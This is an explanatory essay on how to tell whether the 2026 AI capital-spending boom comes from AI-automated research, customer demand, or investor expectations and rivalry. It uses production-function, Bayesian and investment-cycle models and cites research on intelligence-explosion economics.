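# Telling AI compute spending driven by automated research from an investment boom driven by expectations

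## Why can't the size of the spending tell us its cause?

AI compute spending is the money that companies put into specialised chips for AI systems, and into the servers, data centres and power equipment needed to run them. Most of it is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets rather than on running costs such as wages. This spending has roughly doubled in a year, and people disagree about why. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, making chips worth buying for the faster progress they bring. Customers may be buying a great deal of AI. Or companies and their backers may be betting on developments that have not happened yet.

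The two kinds of company that matter most here are hyperscalers and AI labs. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre owners, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. AI labs train frontier models, the most capable ones, and sell services built on them. Some labs, such as Google DeepMind, are part of a hyperscaler. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have mostly rented their computing power, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). That is starting to change. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, in which the company describes plans for its own data centres and expects its capex to "increase significantly".

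Research automation means AI systems doing AI research work that people used to do, such as writing training code or choosing the next experiment. A takeoff is a period in which research automation sharply speeds up AI progress, and that progress leads to further automation. A lab in a takeoff might well want as many chips as it could get, so some observers look for signs of one in capital spending figures.

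### How much money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for 2026, the forecast they give investors, rose from over $640 billion in January to $720-740 billion in October. Most figures in the table below come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the year-earlier figure behind its growth rate comes from Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows the company.

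| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Change on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | $200bn | $220bn |
| Google | $51.4bn | +114% | $175-185bn | $195-205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +30% | $140bn+ (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $115-135bn | $135-145bn |

Wider counts give bigger numbers. Klein adds Oracle and SpaceX to the four companies and finds the six spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion, about seven times their pace when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that analysts at S&P Global expect technology infrastructure spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

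Klein also compares the boom with the size of the American economy. In the third quarter, business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells (the buildings without their contents) was equivalent to 2.5% of US output, against an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Much of the hardware is imported, so not all of this spending went on things made in America. Carpinelli and colleagues found that, for this reason, the boom added a lot to demand in 2025 but rather less to US growth. Klein used the government's first estimate for the quarter. A November revision, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), raised annualised growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because investment was higher than first thought, but this increases total output in dollars by only about 0.15%.

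### What the total leaves mixed together

These figures include more than AI spending. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. The growth in spending reflects AI spending more closely than the level does. Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, and attributed the increase mainly to AI.

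Reported capex can also change when companies' reasons for spending have not. Microsoft now assumes that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), this means more of its future data-centre leases will count as operating leases rather than finance leases, and companies generally leave operating leases out of capex. A data centre can therefore be left out of the total even if it is built on schedule. In October Microsoft also cut its 2026 guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Klein reports that chips and memory are scarce, so part of any rise in spending may reflect higher prices rather than more machines.

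One chip can serve several purposes, which makes the cause of the spending even harder to identify. Microsoft told analysts in October 2025 that it favours "fungible" data centres, which it can use for its own products, other companies' products or research, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. Around the same time its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that about half of the quarter's capital spending had gone on processors and other short-lived equipment. This equipment was for cloud customers, Microsoft's own applications, research and development by its product teams, and the replacement of worn-out machines, but she did not say how much went to each. Nine months later the company still offered no new figure for how it divides capacity between its own services and big customers like OpenAI.

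Carpinelli and colleagues describe the same difficulty across the industry, not only at Microsoft. National statistics include AI in broad categories such as IT equipment and software, and the hyperscalers do not separate AI from conventional cloud business in their accounts. An outsider can add up the total spending quite accurately, but dividing it by purpose is mostly guesswork.

### Three causes, and what would end each

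Since the accounts do not show why a company spent the money, it helps to define each cause by what would have to change for the company to cut the spending.

Spending is *research-driven* if it pays because AI is already measurably speeding up research. The company would cut this spending if the speed-up disappeared, even if sales and expectations stayed the same. Not all spending on research is research-driven in this sense. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, justified paying for the company's own models by saying that "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us". The money goes to research, but his reason is a belief about the long run, and that reason would still hold if AI contributed nothing to Microsoft's research today.

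Spending is *customer-driven* if present sales to outside users justify it, so that it would fall if those sales fell. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives a similar reason: AWS sales grew 39% in a year, and he says of new AI capacity that "customers are gobbling it up". But OpenAI and Meta are both on Amazon's list of new AWS agreements. A lab that rents chips is a paying customer of Amazon, but it may be using them to train its next model, and we would then still need to know the lab's reason for spending.

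Spending is *expectation-driven* if lower expectations for the future would lead the company to cut it, even with present results unchanged. Part of Meta's case for its AI product Muse is of this kind. Meta concedes that Muse takes a great deal of computing power to run, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to profit once revenue reaches scale. Expectation-driven spending is not necessarily foolish, because the expectation may turn out to be right. The category also includes spending pushed up by speculation, supplier financing or fear of a rival.

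All capital spending depends on expectations, which is an obvious objection to treating them as a separate cause. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to forty, so nobody buys either because of this month's sales alone. One workable test is to imagine that everyone expects today's sales and research gains to continue but not to grow. Whatever a company would still buy is driven by customers or research, and the rest is driven by expectations. At Amazon, Jassy forecasts AWS growth of more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028. By this test, capacity for existing orders is customer-driven, while capacity for the 2028 forecast is expectation-driven, even if the forecast is sensible. People outside Amazon probably couldn't separate the two precisely.

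The three causes can all contribute to one company's spending, and even to the purchase of a single chip. One cause can also sustain the spending if another disappears. If Microsoft lost its cloud customers, it might give the same machines to its own researchers and cut nothing. Removing either customer demand or internal research alone would then leave the spending in place, so the percentages attributed to each cause need not add up to 100.

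Strong sales therefore do not prove a takeoff. A model can draft contracts and answer support calls at a healthy profit while doing very little to design its successor. Heavy losses for investors would not rule out a takeoff either, because the people who pay for a technology are often not the ones who gain from it. Investors in fibre-optic cable, for example, lost heavily in the early 2000s while the internet kept growing. Chittum reports that in late October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, erasing $500 billion of market value, even though revenue at its Google Cloud division had more than doubled in a year. Slower growth in search was among investors' main worries. A takeoff could cause losses on a larger scale if fast progress made servers meant to last six years obsolete in two, or if competition passed the gains to customers.

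### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how little we can learn about the cause of the spending from its total. In its odds form, the rule says that the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that one cause accounts for most of the past year's growth in capex and we want to know which. Every number in this table is invented.

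| Main cause | Starting probability | Chance of a capex surge | After seeing the surge | Chance of passing a sharper check | After the check is passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 20% | 90% | 21% | 50% | 58% |
| Customers | 40% | 80% | 38% | 10% | 21% |
| Expectations | 40% | 85% | 40% | 10% | 22% |

A surge in spending is likely whichever cause is at work, so seeing one raises the probability that research is the main cause only from 20% to about 21%. A more informative check would look for a result that is five times as likely if research is the main cause as if either of the others is. Finding that result multiplies the odds by five, from 3:11 to 15:11, and raises the probability from 21% to 58%. Not finding it would lower the probability from 21% to about 13%. This change is smaller because, in this example, the result is absent half the time even when research is the main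 cause.

Growth of 180% instead of 84% would help identify the cause only if one of the causes made growth that large much more likely than the others did, and there is no obvious reason why one would. Enthusiastic investors and paying customers can both fund very rapid growth. Total spending is still some evidence, since flat capex would count against all three explanations, but it does little to distinguish between them.

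Adding more signs of the same boom doesn't help either. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported from the first estimate that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, with a surge in chip imports. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, tied the November revision partly to business investment fuelled by the AI buildout. The capex in hyperscalers' accounts and the national statistics for investment, imports and growth largely reflect the same purchases, so multiplying the odds once for each would double count the evidence.

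A result that fits one cause may fit the other equally well, so a useful check has to give different results depending on the cause. It's best to estimate how probable each possible result would be under each cause before looking at the actual result, and to drop the check if each is about equally probable under both.

Software investment is weak evidence about whether customer demand is driving the spending. Klein points out that business investment in software has stayed on its old trend while spending on computers has shot up. This would count against the customer explanation if companies adopting AI recorded its cost as software investment. But a company that pays for AI by the month, or by the amount of text a model processes, would normally book the cost as a running expense. Software investment could then stay on trend whether there were many customers or hardly any, so the likelihood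 ratio is somewhere near one. A measured speed-up in AI research would be a better check, because customers and investors can't produce one merely by spending money, though it would still have to be shown that the chip orders follow from it.

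## What would automated research do to a lab's compute spending?

To work out what a lab would do with its chips if AI had begun to speed up its research, economists would start from a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The two main inputs to AI research are cognitive labour, which is the thinking done by people or AI systems, and experimental compute, which is the chips on which researchers test their ideas.

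Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a form that economists use widely:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute. The most important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a lab can swap one input for the other. The formula treats σ as constant. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.

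When σ is above 1, research labor and compute are substitutes, so researchers who are short of chips can design fewer, better experiments and lose little. When σ is below 1, they are complements, because someone eventually has to test each idea on a large machine and untested ideas are worth little. When σ is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, and adding only one of them produces no more research.

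AI makes cognitive labour cheap because a lab can run many copies of a model that does a researcher's work. The table shows how research effort changes if cognitive labour grows from 1 to 100 while experimental compute stays at 1, with γ set to one half. Both values of σ are only illustrations.

| Cognitive labour | Research effort if complements (σ = 0.5) | Gain from 1% more experimental compute | Research effort if substitutes (σ = 2) | Gain from 1% more experimental compute |
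|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50% | 1.0 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.91% | 4.3 | 0.24% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.99% | 30 | 0.09% |

A lab would want more chips whether research labour and experimental compute are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, a hundred times the labour only doubles research effort because experiments become the bottleneck, and an extra unit of experimental compute adds almost four times as much research effort as before. If they are substitutes, research effort rises thirtyfold and more experiments add little, so the lab would rather use new chips to run more AI researchers.

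The elasticity makes a much bigger difference to whether a takeoff can happen on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate θA^φR^λ, where A is their present quality, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ is above 1 if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better, and below 1 if they get harder. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If the inputs are complements, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, so a takeoff requires φ to be above 1. In that case human researchers could have started one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, a takeoff only requires φ + λ to be above 1, which is possible given earlier evidence.

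### Estimating the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. They assumed that the labs chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, and looked at how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the rental price of chips. This gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

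Their second version replaces experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which depends on the ratio of experimental compute to training compute. As frontier models grow, each of these experiments needs more compute, so the same chips allow fewer of them. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, meaning that labour and experiments are close to perfect complements.

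The same purchases fit two opposing estimates because the estimates use different prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and labs spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can switch to whatever is cheaper. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. By that measure, labs spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they couldn't manage without it.

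Better data might decide between the two versions, but Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version is also shaky. Its estimate falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just low enough to imply complements, if compute prices are calculated differently.

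One reader of an early version guessed that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, yet it spent more on chips, which a cost-minimising lab wouldn't do. Labs that are hiring as fast as they can, or buying chips at bulk discounts, may not fit the assumption that labs minimise costs. Another reader calculated that the method estimates OpenAI's research compute spending at about $30 million a year, when the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Such an error would not bias σ if it were unrelated to wages and chip prices, but nobody knows whether it is. Both versions also treat all researchers as alike, although faster or more capable researchers might get more out of each chip in cases where adding more researchers would not.

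The most important objection for a takeoff is that better algorithms should reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. The same chips would then run more of both, and progress could keep accelerating even if the two were strong complements. In the version that counts near-frontier experiments, the gain in experiments cancels out unless the lab stops making its models bigger.

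Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, and that seems right. The best test would be for labs to give teams random amounts of labour and compute, but that is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

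### A lab with a fixed stock of chips

We can answer part of this question without knowing σ. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, which it divides between research and customers, and can't get more for now. Assume also that it can move chips freely between the two uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute in roughly these terms, as "a single, fungible pool". In the same filing, Anthropic warns that some leased or dedicated equipment may not suit its needs if they change, so the assumption doesn't hold perfectly.

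In Gan's main scenario the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. Halving the compute cuts the pace to about 71% of what it was. Suppose that customer business has diminishing returns of the same kind. If the lab puts x units into research, the total value it gets is

a√x + b√(100 − x)

where a and b are the values of research and of customer business. The lab does best when one more unit would be worth the same in either use, which happens when x/(100 − x) = (a/b)². If a and b start out equal, it splits its compute evenly. Then AI makes research twice as productive, so that the same compute yields twice the progress. That doubles a, and the best split becomes four to one.

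| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for research | 50 | 80 |
| Compute for customers | 50 | 20 |
| Pace of research | 1 | 2.5 |
| Value of customer business | 1 | 0.63 |
| Value of one more unit of compute | 1 | 1.58 |

Research runs two and a half times as fast rather than twice as fast, because the lab moves chips to research, which has become more productive. In doing so, it gives up more than a third of the value of its customer business. It would also pay 58% more than before for another unit of compute.

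The size of the shift comes from the invented numbers, and even its direction depends on how much the lab wants faster progress. If every doubling of the pace were worth the same fixed sum, the split would stay at 50/50. If the lab only wanted to keep up its old pace, it would need just 12.5 units for research and could use the other 37.5 to serve customers, so automation would cut the research share. A lab trying to stay at the frontier probably wants to go faster than that, but this is an assumption about its aims that automation doesn't guarantee.

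### The signs to look for

If research becomes more productive and the lab still wants more progress, its research compute share should rise. Cunningham and colleagues predict more generally that a lab that minimises costs will spend on each research input in proportion to how strongly research effort responds to it. If 1% more AI researchers would raise research effort by 0.3%, the compute that runs them should take about 30% of the research budget. As AI researchers become more useful, that share should rise. If experiments are the bottleneck, the share spent on experimental compute should grow instead.

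They add that a lab can only act on what it believes its inputs will produce. So a lab that wrongly thought its AI was speeding up research would show the same rising share as one that was right.

Sales can also raise research's share of a lab's compute spending. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, says that Anthropic's revenue has gone as high as $50 million per megawatt of data-centre capacity. At that rate, he says, a lab can spend $10 on serving customers, take in $50, and put all the profit into training. Research would then get $40 of every $50 the lab spends on compute, or 80%. This is the same share as in the worked example, even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

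In Patel's case, customers' money pays for the research, and no customer loses access to compute. In the worked example, the research takes chips that customers would have paid to use. If a lab moved capacity into research while rationing customers or raising prices to drive some away, that would be stronger evidence of automated research than a research budget that grew along with sales. Even then, the lab might be giving up sales today for a model it hopes to sell next year, with people doing most of the work on it.

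Compute prices should also rise while chip supply is fixed. The lab in the example would outbid other users for existing chips, and if several labs were in the same position, rental prices would go up until manufacturers made enough chips to meet demand. A surge in paying customers or investor optimism would have the same effect, so higher prices alone wouldn't show that automated research was the cause.

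The timing of orders may be more informative. Orders driven by automated research should come after research speeds up, whereas orders driven by expectations can come long before. Because chips and data centres take time to deliver and build, the relevant date is when the lab committed the money, not when it switched the equipment on.

Timing isn't a reliable test either, because labs don't always buy compute ahead of results they expect. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon but less certain when the economic returns would follow. He was holding back on compute because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. If a lab like that later bought far more chips, the reason might equally be a research speed-up or the arrival of the revenue.

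In principle, revenue can make AI progress accelerate even while people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute produces better models. They think this loop already operates inside individual companies, although investors still finance most of the labs' budgets based on their expectations. An acceleration in both spending and AI progress would therefore not by itself show that AI was doing the research.

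### Progress without new chips

A takeoff might also not affect hardware spending at all. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. Such systems might improve algorithms, training methods and data faster and faster with a fixed stock of chips. Measures based on computing power would then quickly go out of date.

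Whether this could happen depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, each round of improvement supplies more AI research labour than the next round needs, and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that r is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their own best guess for AI software in general is between 1 and 4.

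A more recent model, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), produced an explosion in 49% of simulations. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both, because improving efficiency alone leaves the tasks that only people can do as a bottleneck, and improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute used for experiments, and therefore the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure.

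That bottleneck is the main objection to the software-only case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from limited data that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and that it is unclear whether they do. Eth and Davidson think labs could work around the bottleneck, because more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson concede that the bottleneck is harder to work around if the experiments worth running have to be nearly as large as frontier training runs.

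Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, meaning that some new methods help only on large enough machines. A lab whose AI researchers produced many such methods would need more hardware to benefit from them, so its chip orders would rise during a takeoff. But labs may have found methods that suit large machines because they kept buying larger machines. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other kinds of methods.

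Even if the software-only argument is right and a lab could speed up without more chips, it might still want them. In the worked example, the value of another unit of compute rose by 58% while the stock stayed fixed, and Eth and Davidson themselves expect hardware to keep growing in practice. Flat capex would therefore be some evidence against a takeoff, but it wouldn't rule one out, because suppliers might have nothing more to sell, lenders might refuse to fund more, or the speed-up might be only a few months old.

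Research-driven spending also doesn't require a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the gain since early 2025 at roughly 9% per point, based on Anthropic engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which are very likely too high. Even a smaller gain could justify buying a lot of chips if faster research were valuable enough.

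### Signs in the wider economy

Some economists look for a takeoff in national statistics rather than in the labs. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether computing was bringing the economy to a point after which growth would keep rising rapidly. The argument again uses the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. If the elasticity is above 1 and information capital keeps improving, production relies on it more and more. Since information capital can also help produce more of itself, growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour holds back the economy as experiments hold back the lab.

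Nordhaus proposed six tests:

- capital can easily replace labour, with an elasticity above 1
- productivity growth is rising
- a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital
- capital is growing faster than output
- information capital makes up a growing share of all capital
- official statistics are missing a growing amount of productivity growth

The conclusion was that "the economic singularity is not near". Only the shares of capital and of information capital pointed towards a singularity, and extrapolating them put it about a century away.

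Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Transformation Tracker* keeps three of these tests, those on productivity growth and the two shares, and adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for twelve indicators in total. The July 1, 2026 update rated two indicators as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The earlier edition, *The Takeoff Tracker*, had the same ratings except that real interest rates were neutral instead of mild.

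The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010, so a long-running trend can count as evidence just by continuing. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets both received their strong ratings this way. Growth in output and productivity, which a transformation would eventually have to raise, is still rated neutral.

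These measures respond late because a lab's research can speed up well before anyone outside produces more. The research first has to yield a better model, and then businesses have to find uses for it. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI might improve much more at optimising algorithms than at other jobs, in which case research could accelerate while economic growth did not. The delay can also be very long if capital replaces labour only slightly more easily than the threshold requires. In a simulation by Nordhaus with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth took about 70 years to explode.

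The Stanford lab dropped the test that compares capital with output because it is unclear which way a transformation would move the ratio. The ratio could rise at first, if companies build up certain kinds of capital before automation raises output much, and then fall once automation does raise output.

Some indicators do move early, but they can also rise without automated research. Real interest rates can rise in advance because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so these rates partly measure expectations. The share of computers and other information equipment in all business equipment rises when companies buy more chips, whatever their reason. It has recently returned to a level last reached in the early 2000s, and no takeoff followed then.

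## How can expectations and rivalry produce the same boom?

A company can double its chip orders because its managers now expect more from AI in future, even if what its AI does today hasn't changed. Economists studied such booms long before AI, and most of their explanations don't assume anyone is foolish. Competition can push spending higher still, even when every company forecasts correctly.

### Investing on good news

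Suppose a company's chips have to earn 40 cents a year for each dollar spent on them, to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. They would earn 30 cents in today's uses and 60 cents after a breakthrough. Buying them is worthwhile if the company thinks the breakthrough is more than one-third likely. If its estimate rises from 20% to 50%, it starts buying, even though its sales and research haven't changed. It can't wait to see whether the breakthrough happens, because data centres take so long to build.

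In *Stock Prices, News, and Economic Fluctuations*, Beaudry and Portier identified a type of shock that moves share prices first and productivity only after a long delay. They interpreted it as news about future technology. After such a shock, investment, consumption and hours worked all rose a few years before productivity did. This account doesn't require anyone to be irrational, and if the news is right, the productivity gains eventually arrive.

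Other evidence gives less support to the idea that good news sets off an investment boom. In standard models, good news makes people feel richer, so they consume more and work less, which leaves less to invest. *Whither News Shocks?* similarly found that investment and hours worked typically fell at first after good news and rose only later. Beaudry and Portier (2013), in *News Driven Business Cycles*, concede that economists still have many problems to solve before they can judge how much news matters. But these studies cover whole economies. A single sector such as AI can draw money and workers from other sectors, so its investment could jump on good news even if total investment didn't.

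Brianti and Cormun (2023), in *Expectation-driven Boom-Bust Cycles*, found that much of what forecasters expected about growth did not come from technology or other fundamentals. Optimism without such a basis tended to come before a boom and then a bust, whereas improvements in technology did not produce a bust. An observer can only use this difference once the boom is over.

Companies' expectations can also be inferred from their spending. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, estimates that a boom would have to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment projected for the biggest American technology companies through 2027. This figure is an estimate of what the companies must believe if their spending is rational, not evidence that productivity has risen.

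### Finding the limit by passing it

Investors may know that demand is growing without knowing where it will stop. Suppose the market can use somewhere between one and ten data centres, with each number equally likely. At first investors expect a limit of 5.5 on average. Once they have built and filled six, the limit must lie between six and ten, so they expect eight. They have an 80% chance of filling a seventh, and they build it. If it stands empty, they learn that the limit was six, and their estimate drops by a quarter even though no customer has left.

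*Informational overshooting, booms, and crashes* (Zeira, 1997) applies this idea to share prices. In the model, dividends grow until a date nobody knows in advance. Each year of growth rules out the earlier stopping dates, so investors expect higher dividends and bid up the price. When growth stops, the price crashes to the level present dividends justify, even though dividends haven't fallen. The investors are rational throughout. Zeira also points out that share prices after many historical crashes were still higher than before the boom, which is hard to explain if the boom was pure mania.

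In *Informational overshooting*, the share price rises too far. In *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?* (Li, 2026), investors also build too much physical capital. Li, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assumes that investors can learn the size of a technological advance only by installing equipment until output falls short of their expectations. Because they have allowed for the risk of overbuilding, Li does not regard the excess as a mistake or conclude that governments should necessarily prevent it.

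Investment in this model doesn't always accelerate on the way to the limit, because its path depends on the hazard rate. This is roughly the chance that the limit is at the current point, given that investors haven't yet passed it. Li shows that investment accelerates if the hazard rate more than halves whenever the confirmed size of the advance doubles. The data-centre example fails this condition because the chance that the present number is the limit rises from 10% with one data centre to 20% with six, which ought to make investors more careful.

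An accelerating boom of this kind therefore needs investors who think a technology that has already beaten expectations may turn out to be enormous. People who take a takeoff seriously probably believe something like this. Their spending could accelerate because they think a takeoff is possible, even if none has started.

In Li's model, such a boom can last a long time, nine years in one numerical example. US spending on equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, reached 11.5% of output in 2000, shortly before the telecom and internet bust. Li finds that the share was only slightly lower in the first quarter of 2026.

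### Share prices in a technological revolution

High share prices make it easier to raise money for chips, so the causes of their rise and fall matter here too. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains both with rational investors. While a new technology is used on a small scale, investors can spread its risks by also owning other things. As good results come in, the whole economy becomes more likely to adopt it. Its risks then affect everyone's wealth, so diversification no longer protects against them. Investors demand a higher return for bearing those risks, which lowers the price they will pay for shares. Eventually this effect outweighs the good results, and shares in the new technology fall even as it succeeds.

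In this model, investors never expect the fall. The fall looks predictable only because historians pick out the technologies that went on to transform the economy. Pástor and Veronesi found supporting patterns in American railway shares before the Civil War and in internet shares up to 2002.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with the original code and disagree. With the standard settings, share prices rise and then fall only if the model fixes one date for deciding whether to adopt the technology. Near that date, a little good news can change the outcome from never adopting to adopting immediately, and risk jumps. If the model allows adoption at any time, risk builds up gradually and prices keep rising, but the ratio of market value to book value does fall. This may explain why the original paper reported that the choice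 of date made little difference.

They also looked for the mechanism in the dotcom crash. The mechanism implies that prices should have fallen while expected profits were still rising, but profits collapsed along with prices. In the AI boom, profits and share prices have so far risen together. This now looks like the weakest of the rational explanations, and it addresses share prices rather than how much equipment companies buy.

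### Forgetting the competition

The best-known account that does require mistakes comes from shipping. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) studied the years 1976 to 2010 for dry bulk carriers, which carry cargoes such as coal, ore and grain. When these ships earned a lot, owners paid high prices for second-hand vessels and ordered many new ones. Ships bought at such times then earned low returns, because the new vessels pushed down earnings when they arrived.

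Shipowners could have predicted this, but they treated a rise in demand as more lasting than it was and underestimated how many ships their competitors would order in response. In the earlier working paper, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) estimated the model formally and needed both errors to explain the data. The published version adds that fairly modest errors can cause very large swings in prices and investment.

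As a crude example, suppose ten shipowners see room for 100 new ships, and each plans to fill whatever gap it expects the others to leave. If each correctly expects the other nine to order ten ships apiece, it orders ten itself. If each expects them to order only eight apiece, it orders 28, and together they order 280. Real owners would be more cautious, but even a small error adds up across the industry when every company makes it at once.

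A glut can also occur because companies misjudge demand, even if they know exactly what their competitors are building. Jeon (2017) describes container lines that ordered many ships when trade was booming in the mid-2000s and took delivery after the 2008 financial crisis. Many people in that industry blame the glut on poor forecasts of demand.

This second error seems less likely for AI, because hyperscalers publish their capex every quarter and can read each other's guidance. But a company that knows a competitor's budget still doesn't know how much prices will fall when all the new capacity opens. The first error, mistaking a temporary surge for a lasting one, is just as easy to make with AI as with ships.

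Excessive optimism might even do some good. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy that can settle with either a little AI capital or a lot. Rational pricing keeps it at the low level, whereas temporary optimism raises valuations enough to fund the move to the high one. If the optimism lasts until enough capital is in place, the equipment remains and wages stay higher even if valuations later fall. If it fades too early, the economy returns to the low level.

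### Two companies that both build

Rivalry can produce a boom even when companies make none of these errors. Suppose two companies will share profits of $12 billion, and extra capacity costs each of them $3 billion. If both build or neither does, they split the profits equally. If only one builds, it takes $11 billion of the $12 billion. The table shows what each company has left after paying for any extra capacity, with company A's result first.

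| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | $3bn, $3bn | $8bn, $1bn |
| A holds back | $1bn, $8bn | $6bn, $6bn |

If B builds, A gets $3 billion by building and $1 billion by holding back. If B holds back, A gets $8 billion by building and $6 billion by holding back. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both build and get $3 billion each, even though each would have gotten $6 billion if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both companies build even if their forecasts are correct. To avoid this, they would have to agree to hold back, which competition law generally forbids.

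This result assumes that building only moves profits from one company to the other. If both built and the extra capacity also raised the total from $12 billion to $20 billion, each would have $7 billion after costs, more than if neither had built. The dilemma disappears once the total passes $18 billion. Critics and defenders of the AI race therefore disagree partly about how much new business the capacity will create. Even in the original table, customers may gain, since they get more capacity and perhaps lower prices.

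*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) applies the dilemma to AI and argues that investing heavily is the best choice for any large firm, because falling behind threatens its existence while overinvesting only costs it money. That is plausible for a lab that sells only AI, but harder to believe of Amazon, which could lose the AI race and still have shops, warehouses and ordinary cloud customers.

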